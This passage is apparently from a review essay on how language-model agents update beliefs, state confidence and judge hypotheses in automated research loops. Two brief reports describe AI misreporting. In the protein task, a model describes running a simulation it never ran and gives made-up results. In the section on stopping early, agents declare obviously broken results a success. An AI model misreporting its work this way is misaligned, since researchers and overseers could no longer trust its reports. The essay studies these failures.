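The products add up to 0.55, which is P(*E*), and dividing each product by 0.55 gives the last column. The result was equally likely under silver and mercury(I), so silver is still one and a half times as probable as mercury(I). Lead is now unlikely but still possible. If the agent had set lead's probability to zero, no later result could have raised it, because the rule multiplies the old probability by each new likelihood.

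The rule specifies how to update probabilities but not which ones to start with. An agent can therefore apply it perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it started at 0.98 for lead without a good reason.

### Predicting one's own change of mind

Before heating the solid, the agent can work out what it will believe after each outcome. There is a 55% chance that the solid stays, which would lower the agent's confidence in lead to 0.09. There is a 45% chance that the solid dissolves, which would raise that confidence to 1, since neither of the others could dissolve. The weighted average is 0.55 × 0.09 + 0.45 × 1, or 0.5, which is the agent's current confidence in lead.

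Under the martingale property, a rational reasoner's probability for a hypothesis equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* that if such a reasoner expected its estimate to rise, it would already have raised it.

This property means that a rational reasoner can't expect its belief to move one way on average, though it may know which direction is more likely. Here the agent knows that its confidence in lead is more likely to fall than to rise, but the fall would be smaller (0.41 against 0.5), so the expected change is zero. It can also foresee that the change will be large. The common summary, that a rational reasoner can't predict the direction of its next change of belief, is therefore slightly loose.

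The property should also hold for a reasoner that is only thinking. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies it to a model's successive answers to the same question. If the property holds, the model's belief doesn't shift systematically across these answers, and it eventually settles.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test that works without knowing the right answers. They take a belief *b* at one point in a model's reasoning and the change Δ*b* that follows, and fit a straight line over many questions:

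Δ*b* = β₀ + β₁*b* + ε

Here ε is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, and for a rational reasoner it should be zero. If it is positive, high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, two claims that start at 0.9 and 0.1 are expected to move apart by 0.08 at the next step.

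The experiment covered six models and three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Models received instructions to question their own view, instructions to argue only for it, or no special instructions. In each setting, either the model reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or two copies of it debated. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought settings. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Oddly, all three exceptions were on the paper questions, with models instructed to argue only for their existing view. Debate reduced the drift, and on forecasts 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, though none differed significantly from zero.

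Forecasts were also worse in settings where the score was further from zero. Chain-of-thought forecasts were slightly better than always answering 50% when the score was around zero, but worse when it was around 0.04. The analysis allowed for differences between models and prompts, but this remains a correlation, and it could not be shown for the papers.

### Entrenchment or a timid start

"Entrenchment" suggests a stubborn reasoner that reads everything in its own favour. A positive score can also arise in a more innocent way. Suppose a model's first statements are too cautious, and its reasoning then corrects them:

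| First statement | Share of these claims that are true | Statement after reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The change in confidence rises by 0.4 when the initial confidence rises by 0.2, so the Martingale Score is 2, many times larger than any that He and colleagues found. Yet the reasoning made the model perfectly calibrated and, if there are equally many claims of each kind, improved its Brier score from 0.20 to 0.16. The model violated the martingale property because it was underconfident at first, when it should already have said 0.8 and 0.2. Telling it to doubt its first impressions would make this underconfidence worse.

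The results give some support to each reading. Beliefs had a small tendency to move towards the truth, which fits a timid start, but the link between high scores and poor forecasts fits entrenchment better. One could check this directly by counting how many of the claims that start at 0.6 come true. If about 80% do, the model was right to become more confident.

It is also unclear whose beliefs the score describes. A second model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step. It was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer, starting with its belief before reading any steps. So the score may partly reflect how a reader responds to a long argument for one side. He and colleagues found that other judges, including two people, mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but those judges did the same task, so they may have been swayed by the same argument.

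The main limitation for hypothesis loops is that the models received no outside evidence while reasoning and had only what was in the prompt. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and only one, DeepSeek R1, was trained to reason at length. Its beliefs drifted significantly less than the others' did.

### When results come in

Akke and colleagues applied the same score to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the models received real experimental data. In one task, the model looked for the best conditions for a chemical reaction among 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature. In each of ten rounds, it picked five combinations and received their results from a table of published measurements. A judge model read the model's reasoning and estimated the probability it assigned to each option, such as a particular solvent, being part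 of the best combination.

They first had to correct a flaw in the score. If a judge happens to read a belief as higher than it is, the next reading will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have fallen. These errors lower the slope. In a simulation, a perfectly rational agent scored −0.035 for this reason alone, and about zero after the correction. The flaw can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and may even have made them too low.

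After the correction, the scores were negative at every step. Options that the models had favoured tended to lose probability, and options they had rejected tended to gain it. A second measure compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For a rational agent, the two are equal on average. In the hot-water test, the expected squared movement and the expected fall in uncertainty (measured as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities) are both 0.31. The models' beliefs moved too far for the fall in uncertainty, about three times as far on the first results as on later ones. The same happened when the researchers replaced the chemistry with unrelated words such as "Lamborghini" and "birch".

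Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to new data rather than keeping too close to their initial beliefs. As with the positive scores, another reading is possible, because a model that starts out overconfident and is corrected by the evidence will also get a negative score. Such correction might explain much of the change after the first results, but it is a less natural explanation for the later steps. Igoe and colleagues also found that models changed their probabilities too much after each new result.

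On the hacking-group task in AthenaBench, by contrast, models mostly kept naming the same group however much evidence they received. Language models therefore don't consistently update too little or too much. The direction of the error seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on whether the prompt asks for a probability or only for an answer.

### Whether models can follow Bayes' rule

The Martingale Score shows only that something is wrong with a set of updates. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models' probabilities with the correct ones.

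They first tested coherence by putting 30 groups of related forecasting questions to three models and checking whether the answers exposed the model to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. When the model answered each question in a separate conversation, the failure rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the US presidential election in 2028, and a 55% chance that somebody else would. Someone who paid 50 cents for a bet on the first outcome and 55 cents for a bet on the second, with the winning bet returning a dollar, would be sure to lose five cents. The model also gave a 90% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $140 on some day in 2026 but only an 80% chance that it would close below $150.

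When the models answered related questions in the same conversation, Gemini failed on 10% of the groups and Gemma 4 31B on one of the 30. Part of the contrast with separate conversations comes from the method. Any discrepancy counted as a failure, and the software sampled answers with some randomness, so the same question asked twice could have produced different numbers. In a single conversation, a model can take its earlier answer of 50% and subtract it from 100%. This shows that it can keep its numbers consistent, but it might not report the same belief in a new conversation. Designers of scaffolds that ask about each hypothesis in a fresh conversation shouldn't assume that the answers are consistent.

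The main test of updating used invented proteins, which could not have appeared in any model's training data. In a small example, a sample is equally likely at first to be any of four proteins. The model is given the distribution of a property called the Helix-Torsion Index for each protein, and an experiment measures a value of −1.47 in the sample. The average is −0.78 for Xylocorein and 0.94 for Nebulase. Given how widely each varies, the measured value is about 29 times as likely if the sample is Xylocorein as if it is Nebulase. The other two proteins almost never produce such a value.

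| Protein | Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 31B without reasoning | Gemma 4 31B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 0.967 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
| Nebulase | 0.033 | 0.357 | 0.033 |
| Thalassogen | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cryovitin | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Without reasoning, the model picked the right protein but gave it much too low a probability. In the full test, with eight proteins and six experiments, the weaker models did no better than guessing. Filbry and colleagues also ran a program that updated by Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. By the end, every model without reasoning gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the program did.

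Reasoning removed most of this gap. The three newer models came close to the exact probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program throughout. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors or cases where the model ran out of tokens before finishing. The models also often wasted thousands of tokens rechecking a correct answer.

In a harder version, the properties depend on each other in ways that no formula covers, and the usual solution is to simulate many random samples. Without the ability to run code, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this method, but then described running a simulation and reported made-up results. In one example, it gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and gave that protein 27%. Across the full test, its probabilities with code were close to the correct ones.

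These strong results make it hard to maintain that language models cannot do Bayesian updating. But the researchers supplied every hypothesis, every starting probability and all the information needed to calculate the likelihoods, so the protein task tests updating and not the generation of hypotheses. An agent that has never thought of thallium can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still misidentify thallium as lead. Scientists also rarely know the likelihoods, and on the real biological hypotheses used by Igoe and colleagues, models did no better on average than answering 50% every time.

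Filbry and colleagues also used a game of 20 Questions, in which the model had to come up with the candidate animals itself. Nobody knows the correct likelihoods for this game, so they tested whether the model's overall judgement of an animal agreed with its separate judgements of how well the animal fitted each answer. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The scaffold let the model add new animals each round, which isn't possible under strict Bayesian updating because a hypothesis that starts at zero probability stays there. Any loop that generates hypotheses as it goes has to depart from strict updating, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much probability a new hypothesis should get.

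### Where a stated confidence comes from

When a model writes "85% confident", the number might reflect something in the network that tracks whether the answer is right, or it might only be what people tend to write after an answer.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested whether Gemma 3 27B works out its confidence rating while answering a question or only when asked for the rating. The model answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence, without writing out any reasoning. The main confidence signal appeared at the line break right after the answer, before the position where the model writes its rating. When the researchers copied the network's activity at that line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Preventing the model from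 attending to the question and answer when it gave the rating made almost no difference.

The signal also contained information beyond the probabilities the model had assigned to the words of its answer. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity after the answer explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model automatically evaluates how well its answer fits the question and retrieves the result when asked. The evaluation is informative but far from perfect, as the model rated a right answer above a wrong one about 71% of the time.

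Other models have a useful internal signal that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL, a small model that answers questions about images, on pictures degraded in various ways. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even in poor light, where only 22% of its answers were right. An internal measure separated right answers from wrong ones far better than stated confidence did. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) likewise found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above the probabilities models assigned to their answers, and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy.

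### Why it runs high

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced the excess confidence to a small part of the network. They studied cases where two models, each with about three billion parameters, had confidently given a wrong answer. They then edited the conversation so that the model seemed to have given a different answer, and compared the network's activity in the two versions. Most of the push towards high confidence came from a few components in the middle and later layers, and these were largely the same across different sets of questions. Cutting less than 0.6% of the connections removed about three quarters of that push.

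These components don't seem to check whether the answer is true. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model said "architect", but the right answer is "politician". On questions like this, replacing the model's answer with the right one lowered its confidence, but replacing it with a plausible wrong one, such as "priest", lowered it almost as much. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in its own answer rather than in the true one.

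This seems to conflict with the informative signal in Gemma, but both findings could be right. Zhao and colleagues selected cases in which the true answer made the model less confident. A completely different set of components was at work in other cases, where the true answer made the model more confident. A model could have a rough internal signal of whether it is right and also a general upward push on its confidence that outweighs that signal.

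Weakening the push toward overconfidence improves calibration. On questions taken from Google searches, it cut the expected calibration error from 0.55 to 0.10 in one model and from 0.51 to 0.09 in the other. But the models answered only about a fifth of these questions correctly, so stating 20% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.16, where lower is better. The models' best Brier scores after the intervention were 0.159 and 0.199. Their stated confidence had fallen, but it was not much better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

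In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) suggest that certainty is the default. They gave Qwen3-4B, with reasoning turned off, short puzzles such as one about a pencil in a red, white or blue box. If the pencil isn't in the white box, nobody can tell whether it is in the blue one. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of such cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it could say "I don't know", and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Many parts of the network contributed to a confident answer, while doubt depended on a small set of features that sometimes activated too weakly. Boosting 20 of these features corrected 32 of the 34 errors in worded answers but only one of the 241 errors in numerical ratings.

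The 80% figure may exaggerate the problem, because the prompt requested the model's confidence "about the answer", and a high rating could have meant certainty that the answer was unknown. Still, the contrast casts some doubt on scaffolds that rely on numerical confidence.

These findings don't fully explain where the bias comes from. Zhao and colleagues point to earlier evidence that training on human preferences makes models more overconfident, but they didn't compare models before and after such training. The studies of mechanisms also used small or medium-sized models, mostly without reasoning. Models aren't always overconfident, either. When Igoe and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol about biological hypotheses, both tended to give probabilities that were too low.

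### Acting on a degree of belief

Bayesians traditionally measure a person's degree of belief by the bets they would accept. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues applied a version of this test to ten models. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and declining to answer scored zero. The expected score from answering with confidence *c* is *c* − (1 − *c*)λ, so a model should answer only if *c* is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 91% for a penalty of 10 points and 99% for a penalty of 100.

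On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the models' average confidence at penalties of 10 or more ranged from 51% to 94%. They should have declined most questions at the highest penalties, but they answered nearly all of them. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. When the researchers instead applied the formula to the models' own confidence figures, every model lost fewer points.

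The probabilities the models stated contained useful information that the models didn't use in their decisions. Wang and colleagues allow that a model's decisions might fit some internal probability better than the one it states. If so, the stated probability isn't the degree of belief that the model acts on.

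## How self-assessed confidence misleads a loop

A scaffold can use an agent's confidence to decide when to stop the loop, which hypothesis to keep and what to investigate next, so any error in that confidence affects the research itself. If a model answers a single question with 85% confidence and should have said 60%, a reader can discount the answer. In a loop, the scaffold acts on the 85% and may never run the test that would have exposed the mistake.

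### Stopping before the decisive test

*Cognitive Loop via In-Situ Optimization* (Cheng, Broadbent and Chappell, 2025) describes CLIO, a Microsoft system that stops when the agent is confident enough. The model proposes several next steps, and the program follows each one in a fresh context. A line of reasoning ends when the agent considers the problem solved, when its confidence reaches a set threshold, or when the line reaches a maximum depth. The model then combines the results into an answer. To prevent early stopping, CLIO lets the agent end a line of reasoning only after it has explored enough. Without the depth limit, the agent kept prompting itself to continue and drifted into wrong answers.

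The team tested CLIO on 152 biology and medicine questions from Humanity's Last Exam, without tools or outside data. GPT-4.1 answered 13 correctly on its own and 34 when several CLIO runs were combined. Judging by the reported gain from combining runs, the ordinary version of CLIO answered about 22. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered 21 at its high setting. So a loop guided by its own confidence can help even with nothing outside the model to correct it, though the best version still failed on 118 questions.

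In Cheng and colleagues' immunology examples, the agent's uncertainty tended to fall before right answers and rise before wrong ones. But in one failed run it stayed low throughout, and CLIO never opened a new line of reasoning in response to the slight rise. In another, it swung up and down as the agent tried and failed to resolve its doubts, and the agent still gave an answer. Uncertainty even started slightly higher in runs that ended in right answers than in those that ended in wrong ones. These are correlations, some from single examples, but they show that an agent can be wrong while its uncertainty stays low.

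In the unknown-ion example, silver, lead and mercury(I) are equally likely after the white precipitate forms. Suppose the scaffold stops the loop when the agent's confidence in a hypothesis reaches 0.8, and an overconfident agent assigns lead a probability of 0.85. The loop ends before the hot-water test, and the agent is right one time in three. A calibrated agent would assign lead 0.33 and continue to the test.

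A confidence threshold can be a reasonable stopping rule. If the agent is calibrated, at most one in five of the hypotheses it accepts at 0.8 or above will be false. But if its confidence fluctuates for no good reason, checking it after every step makes the loop likely to stop on an unusually high reading. If each check has an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing the threshold, the chance that at least one of ten checks does so is about 40%.

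Agents sometimes declare success too soon. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts to have agents do machine-learning research, three of which failed. The agents said that obviously broken results, such as an error of exactly zero, validated the hypothesis. The team observed this behavior but didn't measure how often it happened.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, counted something similar in 95 failed runs, mostly on general question-answering tasks. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A Claude model did the labelling. The sample contains no successful runs, and agents may fail to act on contrary evidence just as often in those.

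None of these studies varied an agent's confidence while keeping its evidence the same, so the claim that high confidence causes agents to stop too soon is plausible but not yet shown by experiment.

In *Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference*, Cheng, Broadbent and colleagues (2026) used a later version of CLIO to design a molecule for a type of battery, working with chemists who made and tested the candidates. The leading candidate improved the voltage, but measurements showed that its reaction didn't reverse well, and a rechargeable battery needs one that does. None of the programs that predicted the molecule's properties had flagged this, so a loop that stopped when the predictions looked good would have missed the fault. CLIO proposed competing explanations and tests to distinguish them, traced the fault to pairing with potassium ions, and suggested a replacement that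 worked much better.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Duan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization*, use confidence to decide which hypotheses to keep and which to rewrite. Their system, HypoAgents, is unrelated to HypoAgent, the loop over a knowledge graph. It starts with a set of hypotheses about a research question, searches a collection of papers for relevant passages, updates the probability of each hypothesis, and rewrites the most uncertain ones. It stops when the entropy of the probabilities settles or after a fixed number of rounds.

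The starting probabilities are already doubtful because they depend partly on novelty, which is no reason to think that a hypothesis is true. A language model scores each hypothesis for novelty, relevance and feasibility, and the system turns the weighted scores into probabilities. Suppose two hypotheses both score 0.8 for relevance and 0.7 for feasibility, but one scores 0.9 for novelty and the other 0.3. With equal weights, the more novel one starts at 0.57 and the other at 0.43. Peirce might still have accepted such scores as reasons to test one hypothesis before another.

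HypoAgents updates the probability of each hypothesis by having the model estimate how likely each retrieved passage would be if that hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule requires comparing how well rival hypotheses predict the same evidence, but HypoAgents retrieves separate passages for each one. A hypothesis can therefore overtake another because the search happened to find more text that supports it.

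The probabilities at the end of one round become the starting probabilities for the next. This is correct only if the next round brings new evidence. Suppose a hypothesis starts at a probability of 0.5, and a result is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 1, so the probability rises to 0.75. If the agent then reads the same result in its notes and again in a summary, and treats each reading as new evidence, the odds become 27 to 1 and the probability 0.96, even though the second and third readings added no information.

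HypoAgents can count the same evidence more than once because its collection of papers never changes. If a hypothesis stays the same between rounds, the search will probably return the same passages. If two hypotheses start out equally probable, and the passages have an estimated likelihood of 0.6 under one and 0.4 under the other, one round raises the probability of the first to 0.6, and twelve rounds with the same passages raise it to 0.99. The real effect is probably smaller because the system rewrites uncertain hypotheses as it runs, but Duan and colleagues don't measure it. They report that entropy fell by 0.92 bits over twelve rounds and interpret this as growing certainty, but counting the same passages repeatedly would also lower entropy.

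The hypotheses did improve by another measure, in which a language model compared them with the abstracts of the published papers that the questions came from. Over twelve rounds, their average Elo rating rose from 98.5 points below the abstracts to 17.8 above. But this measures only which text the model preferred, and nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true. The experiments also didn't include the same loop without the probabilities, so it is unclear whether updating them contributed anything.

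Whether models double count is a separate question, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested directly. A model had to estimate the probability of a hidden yes-or-no fact from six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt also gave the information needed to work out how far reports from the same source tended to err together, so the researchers could calculate the exact answer. The table shows what three agreeing reports from one source are worth:

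| Correlation between the reports | Equivalent number of independent reports | Probability, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 | 0.65 |

A common precaution is to tell the model to count each source once. When the reports were exact copies, this instruction reduced Claude Haiku 5.5's average squared error by 0.030, which suggests that it had been counting the copies as separate evidence. When the reports were independent, the same instruction raised the error of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.044. Both models followed it in all 744 cases and so discarded useful evidence.

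Double counting therefore seems to be a real failure in at least one current model, though the degree varies between models. An agent in a loop also has a harder task than these models did, because its notes rarely include how strongly its pieces of evidence depend on one another.

### Rewarding a change of mind

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model's beliefs to choose what to explore. The system is given datasets but no research question. It proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it on the data, and receives a reward if the result changes whether the model believes the hypothesis. It then searches further in directions that have produced such surprises, while still trying some it has seldom visited.

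To measure a belief, the system asks the model many times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the result and then with it. Suppose the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before seeing the result and once out of 10 afterwards. The system adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false" to the first 10 answers, so the initial belief is 9/12, or 0.75. It then pools these with the 10 later answers, which gives 10/22, or 0.45. The belief has crossed 0.5, so the result counts as a surprise.

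With 500 hypotheses per dataset, this search found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods. About 67% of its surprises also surprised people with postgraduate degrees in science or engineering. When the researchers instead rewarded hypotheses that the model called surprising, interesting or useful, the share was only 11–21%. So measuring how evidence changes a model's belief can be much more informative than asking the model for its opinion.

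But a large change in the model's belief may only mean that the model was badly wrong beforehand. A result that every expert expects would then earn a reward. A faulty experiment could earn one too, because a bug in the code can produce a very surprising result. Two annotators judged about 98% of 175 sampled experiments valid, which is reassuring, but the sample came from one dataset and wasn't limited to surprising results. A search that rewards surprise would tend to select any faulty experiments that produced surprising results. The study didn't test this inference from how the reward works.

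The team has since demonstrated a different fault in AutoDiscovery, which asks for the model's initial belief about each hypothesis without giving it the results from earlier in the run. Suppose a run finds, contrary to the model's initial belief, that fish species evolve faster in cold lakes than in warm ones. The hypothesis that they evolve more slowly in warm lakes should then no longer count as surprising, but the system can receive a second reward for the same discovery.

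In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) asked experts to review surprising hypotheses. The experts judged that earlier results had already provided useful evidence about 13 of 44 (29.5%) in neuroscience and 8 of 32 (25%) in social science.

The proposed correction shows the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses, with their results, before asking for its initial belief. This lowered the average number of surprises in a run of 200 hypotheses from 85 to 53, and the team calls the eliminated 37% spurious. The 37% is a net figure, because the new beliefs removed 53.5% of the original surprises but also created new ones equal to 16% of the original number.

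Using the corrected beliefs as the reward didn't by itself lead to more real surprises. The reward affected which branch the system explored, but the system still picked at random from the untested hypotheses in that branch. The team therefore changed how the system picks a hypothesis. The new version skips a hypothesis if earlier results already change the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, removes near-duplicates, and prefers hypotheses unlike those it has tested.

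Together these changes produced 30.6% more surprises under the corrected measure, or about 41 more per run of 500. Removing duplicates from the original search accounted for roughly half of this gain. The result is also somewhat circular, because the system avoids hypotheses that earlier results make predictable, and the measure counts results that weren't predictable from earlier ones. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may also make the system less likely to return to an old finding when stronger or conflicting evidence would make that worthwhile.

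### Testing many hypotheses against one threshold

An agent that considers many hypotheses can accept false ones even if its own confidence threshold rejects most of them. Suppose it has 16 false hypotheses, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing the threshold. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, and on average 1.6 pass. If the agent also has two true hypotheses, each with an 80% chance of passing, then on average 1.6 true ones pass as well, so about half of the hypotheses it accepts are false.

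In practice, the chances are seldom independent. If the same mistake affects all 16 hypotheses, they may pass or fail together. There would then be only a 10% chance that any pass, but the average number would still be 1.6 because all 16 would pass at once. Keeping only the hypothesis with the highest confidence does not help much either, because the agent has often overrated it.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of accepted findings that are false. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes a hypothetical automated system that tests two thousand hypotheses overnight. With a 5% error rate per test, about 100 hypotheses would pass even if all of them were false.

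In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured this failure in systems where one model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as a tendency to draw orange cats when asked for cats in kitchens. The existing methods they tested had false discovery rates between 0.4 and 0.95, so in the worst case almost every reported pattern was false.

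They then set aside half of each method's queries to test its findings on fresh outputs and applied a statistical correction for the number of hypotheses. This brought the rate down to about the target of 0.1, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. Their new method recovered some of that loss.

These figures may not hold in chemistry or biology. Some of the false patterns probably came from generalising too readily from a few examples rather than from testing too many hypotheses. But the study shows that a system can report mostly false findings when it chooses them by its own judgement. AutoDiscovery faces the same risk because it tests 500 hypotheses on one dataset. Some of the results it counts as surprising could be chance patterns, even if an expert also finds them surprising.

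### A judge that makes the same mistakes

A scaffold can ask a second model to approve each hypothesis, but this helps much less if the judge makes the same mistakes as the proposer. Suppose 30% of an agent's answers are wrong. Each judge approves every right answer and misses 20% of the errors that it is able to recognise. The table shows how many of the accepted answers are wrong if the judges can recognise all the errors, and if half the errors lie in a blind spot that every judge shares:

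| Number of judges | No shared blind spot | Half the errors in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 18.2% |
| Very many | Almost 0% | 17.6% |

When judges share a blind spot, the first one helps somewhat and the rest hardly help at all. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives this limit in general form, and *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) proves a similar result for groups of critics. Both are mathematical results that follow if the blind spot exists, but experiments have to establish how large it is.

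Several measurements suggest that models share many errors. *Pramana* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. If a question had three wrong options and the models picked among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. *Pramana* also cites evidence that judges favour answers from models related to them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.67 to 0.96 between pairs of models on mathematics and programming problems, so adding a different model often gives less protection than an independent check would.

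*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades* also cites a finding that 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but caught the same errors when they were presented as someone else's. This is strong evidence against relying on self-checking, but it doesn't show a blind spot of the kind in the table. The models could evidently recognise the errors, and missed them because the errors were their own.

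According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models adopt an outside error more often when it matches an answer they already find plausible. An agent that favours lead as the answer is therefore especially likely to accept a judge's wrong verdict of lead. If the agent then counts that verdict as independent evidence, it double counts a mistake that both were inclined to make.

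In HypoAgents, language models propose the hypotheses, set their starting probabilities, estimate the likelihoods and judge the final quality. If they share a preference for a certain kind of idea, that preference can influence every stage. The experiments don't show whether it did.

### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

Takahara and Mizoguchi built the registry for their crystal-structure agent as part of a scaffold called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP), published in July 2026. The registry makes an agent's confidence easy to inspect, so researchers can look for some of these failures in a working system.

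When the agent proposes a hypothesis, it states a prior probability, a reason for that probability, and an observation that would test the hypothesis. After each piece of evidence, it states a new probability and explains it. HEP doesn't calculate these numbers with Bayes' rule. The registry stores each step permanently, so a researcher can see which result changed each probability. The agent can create a hypothesis from scratch, take inspiration from an existing one, refine one, or merge several. It can refine or merge only hypotheses that have evidence attached.

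HEP also lets a computed result change a probability only if the agent certifies the result as trustworthy and explains why both the set-up and the output are sound. Otherwise the registry records the result without changing the probability. The thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2 limit which verdicts the agent can give. If the agent can't test a hypothesis any further, it can shelve the hypothesis and give a reason.

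These rules prevent the agent from changing its mind without citing anything. But the agent decides whether the evidence passes the gate and how far the probability moves. It could apply stricter standards to results it dislikes, and the registry would accept its decisions. The study doesn't show whether this happened.

Takahara and Mizoguchi compared HEP with a planning agent that carried out a plan and then replanned. Both used GPT-5.5 and the same computational tools, with three runs each. In the planning agent's runs, 83% of the classified steps were tests and none were belief updates. In HEP's runs, 78% of the steps that recorded evidence led directly to a belief update.

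This difference is less informative than it looks. The planning agent had no tool for stating a belief, whereas HEP required the agent to state one, and the analysis automatically counted a change to a probability in the registry as a belief update. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that prompts about belief might also have produced updates. The comparison shows that HEP gets an agent to write its beliefs down, but not that those beliefs were more accurate or that the agent reached better conclusions than the planning agent.

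HEP also depends on the model using it. GPT-5.5 proposed 14.7 hypotheses per run on average and reached a conclusion on every one. GPT-4.1 proposed only 4.0, and in one of its three runs it did calculations but never attached the results to any hypothesis, so the evidence couldn't change its beliefs.

### When high confidence is never overturned

Across the three research tasks, evidence moved the agent's confidence in some hypotheses from below 0.5 to above it, and in others from above to below. But the agent eventually declared every hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 to be supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have reserved high priors for hypotheses that deserved them, or that it may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough.

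On the first reading, the agent's priors were probably too low. If a calibrated agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of ten independent hypotheses, all ten will be true only about 11% of the time. A run of successes could therefore mean that the agent was too cautious when it proposed the hypotheses, which is also the innocent explanation of a positive Martingale Score. On the second reading, the agent was confident from the start and chose or interpreted its tests to match that confidence. The registry can't show which reading is right because the agent supplied both the probabilities and the verdicts, so somebody else would have to test the same hypotheses.

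The priors also rose with the way the agent had formed the hypothesis:

| How the agent formed the hypothesis | Average prior |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.35 |
| Inspired by another hypothesis | 0.56 |
| By refining one | 0.70 |
| By merging several | 0.81 |

Takahara and Mizoguchi consider this pattern consistent because refined and merged hypotheses build on ideas that the agent has already tested. Their explanation has some merit, since a hypothesis may start at a confidence of 0.35 and reach 0.95 by the time the agent merges it. The merged hypothesis can then reasonably start much higher than its parents did.

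If a new hypothesis asserts everything its parents assert, its starting confidence can't be higher than their current confidence. "The structure depends on charge and on size" can't be more probable than "the structure depends on charge". If two parents each have a probability of 0.9 and are independent, their conjunction has a probability of 0.81. With four such parents it is 0.66, and even if they were dependent it couldn't exceed 0.9. Adding detail to a hypothesis has the same effect, because a more detailed claim has more ways to be false.

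A merged hypothesis can legitimately be more probable than its parents if its claim is weaker than theirs. Suppose one parent is that charge determines the structure of every compound, and the other is that size does. Both are false if charge determines the structure of some compounds and size that of others. A merged rule that assigns each factor to the right compounds doesn't imply either parent, so it can be more probable than both. Some of the agent's final rules have this form, with a main rule and a list of exceptions. We can't tell from the averages whether a particular prior was coherent, because that depends on the exact claims and the parents' probabilities at the moment of merging.

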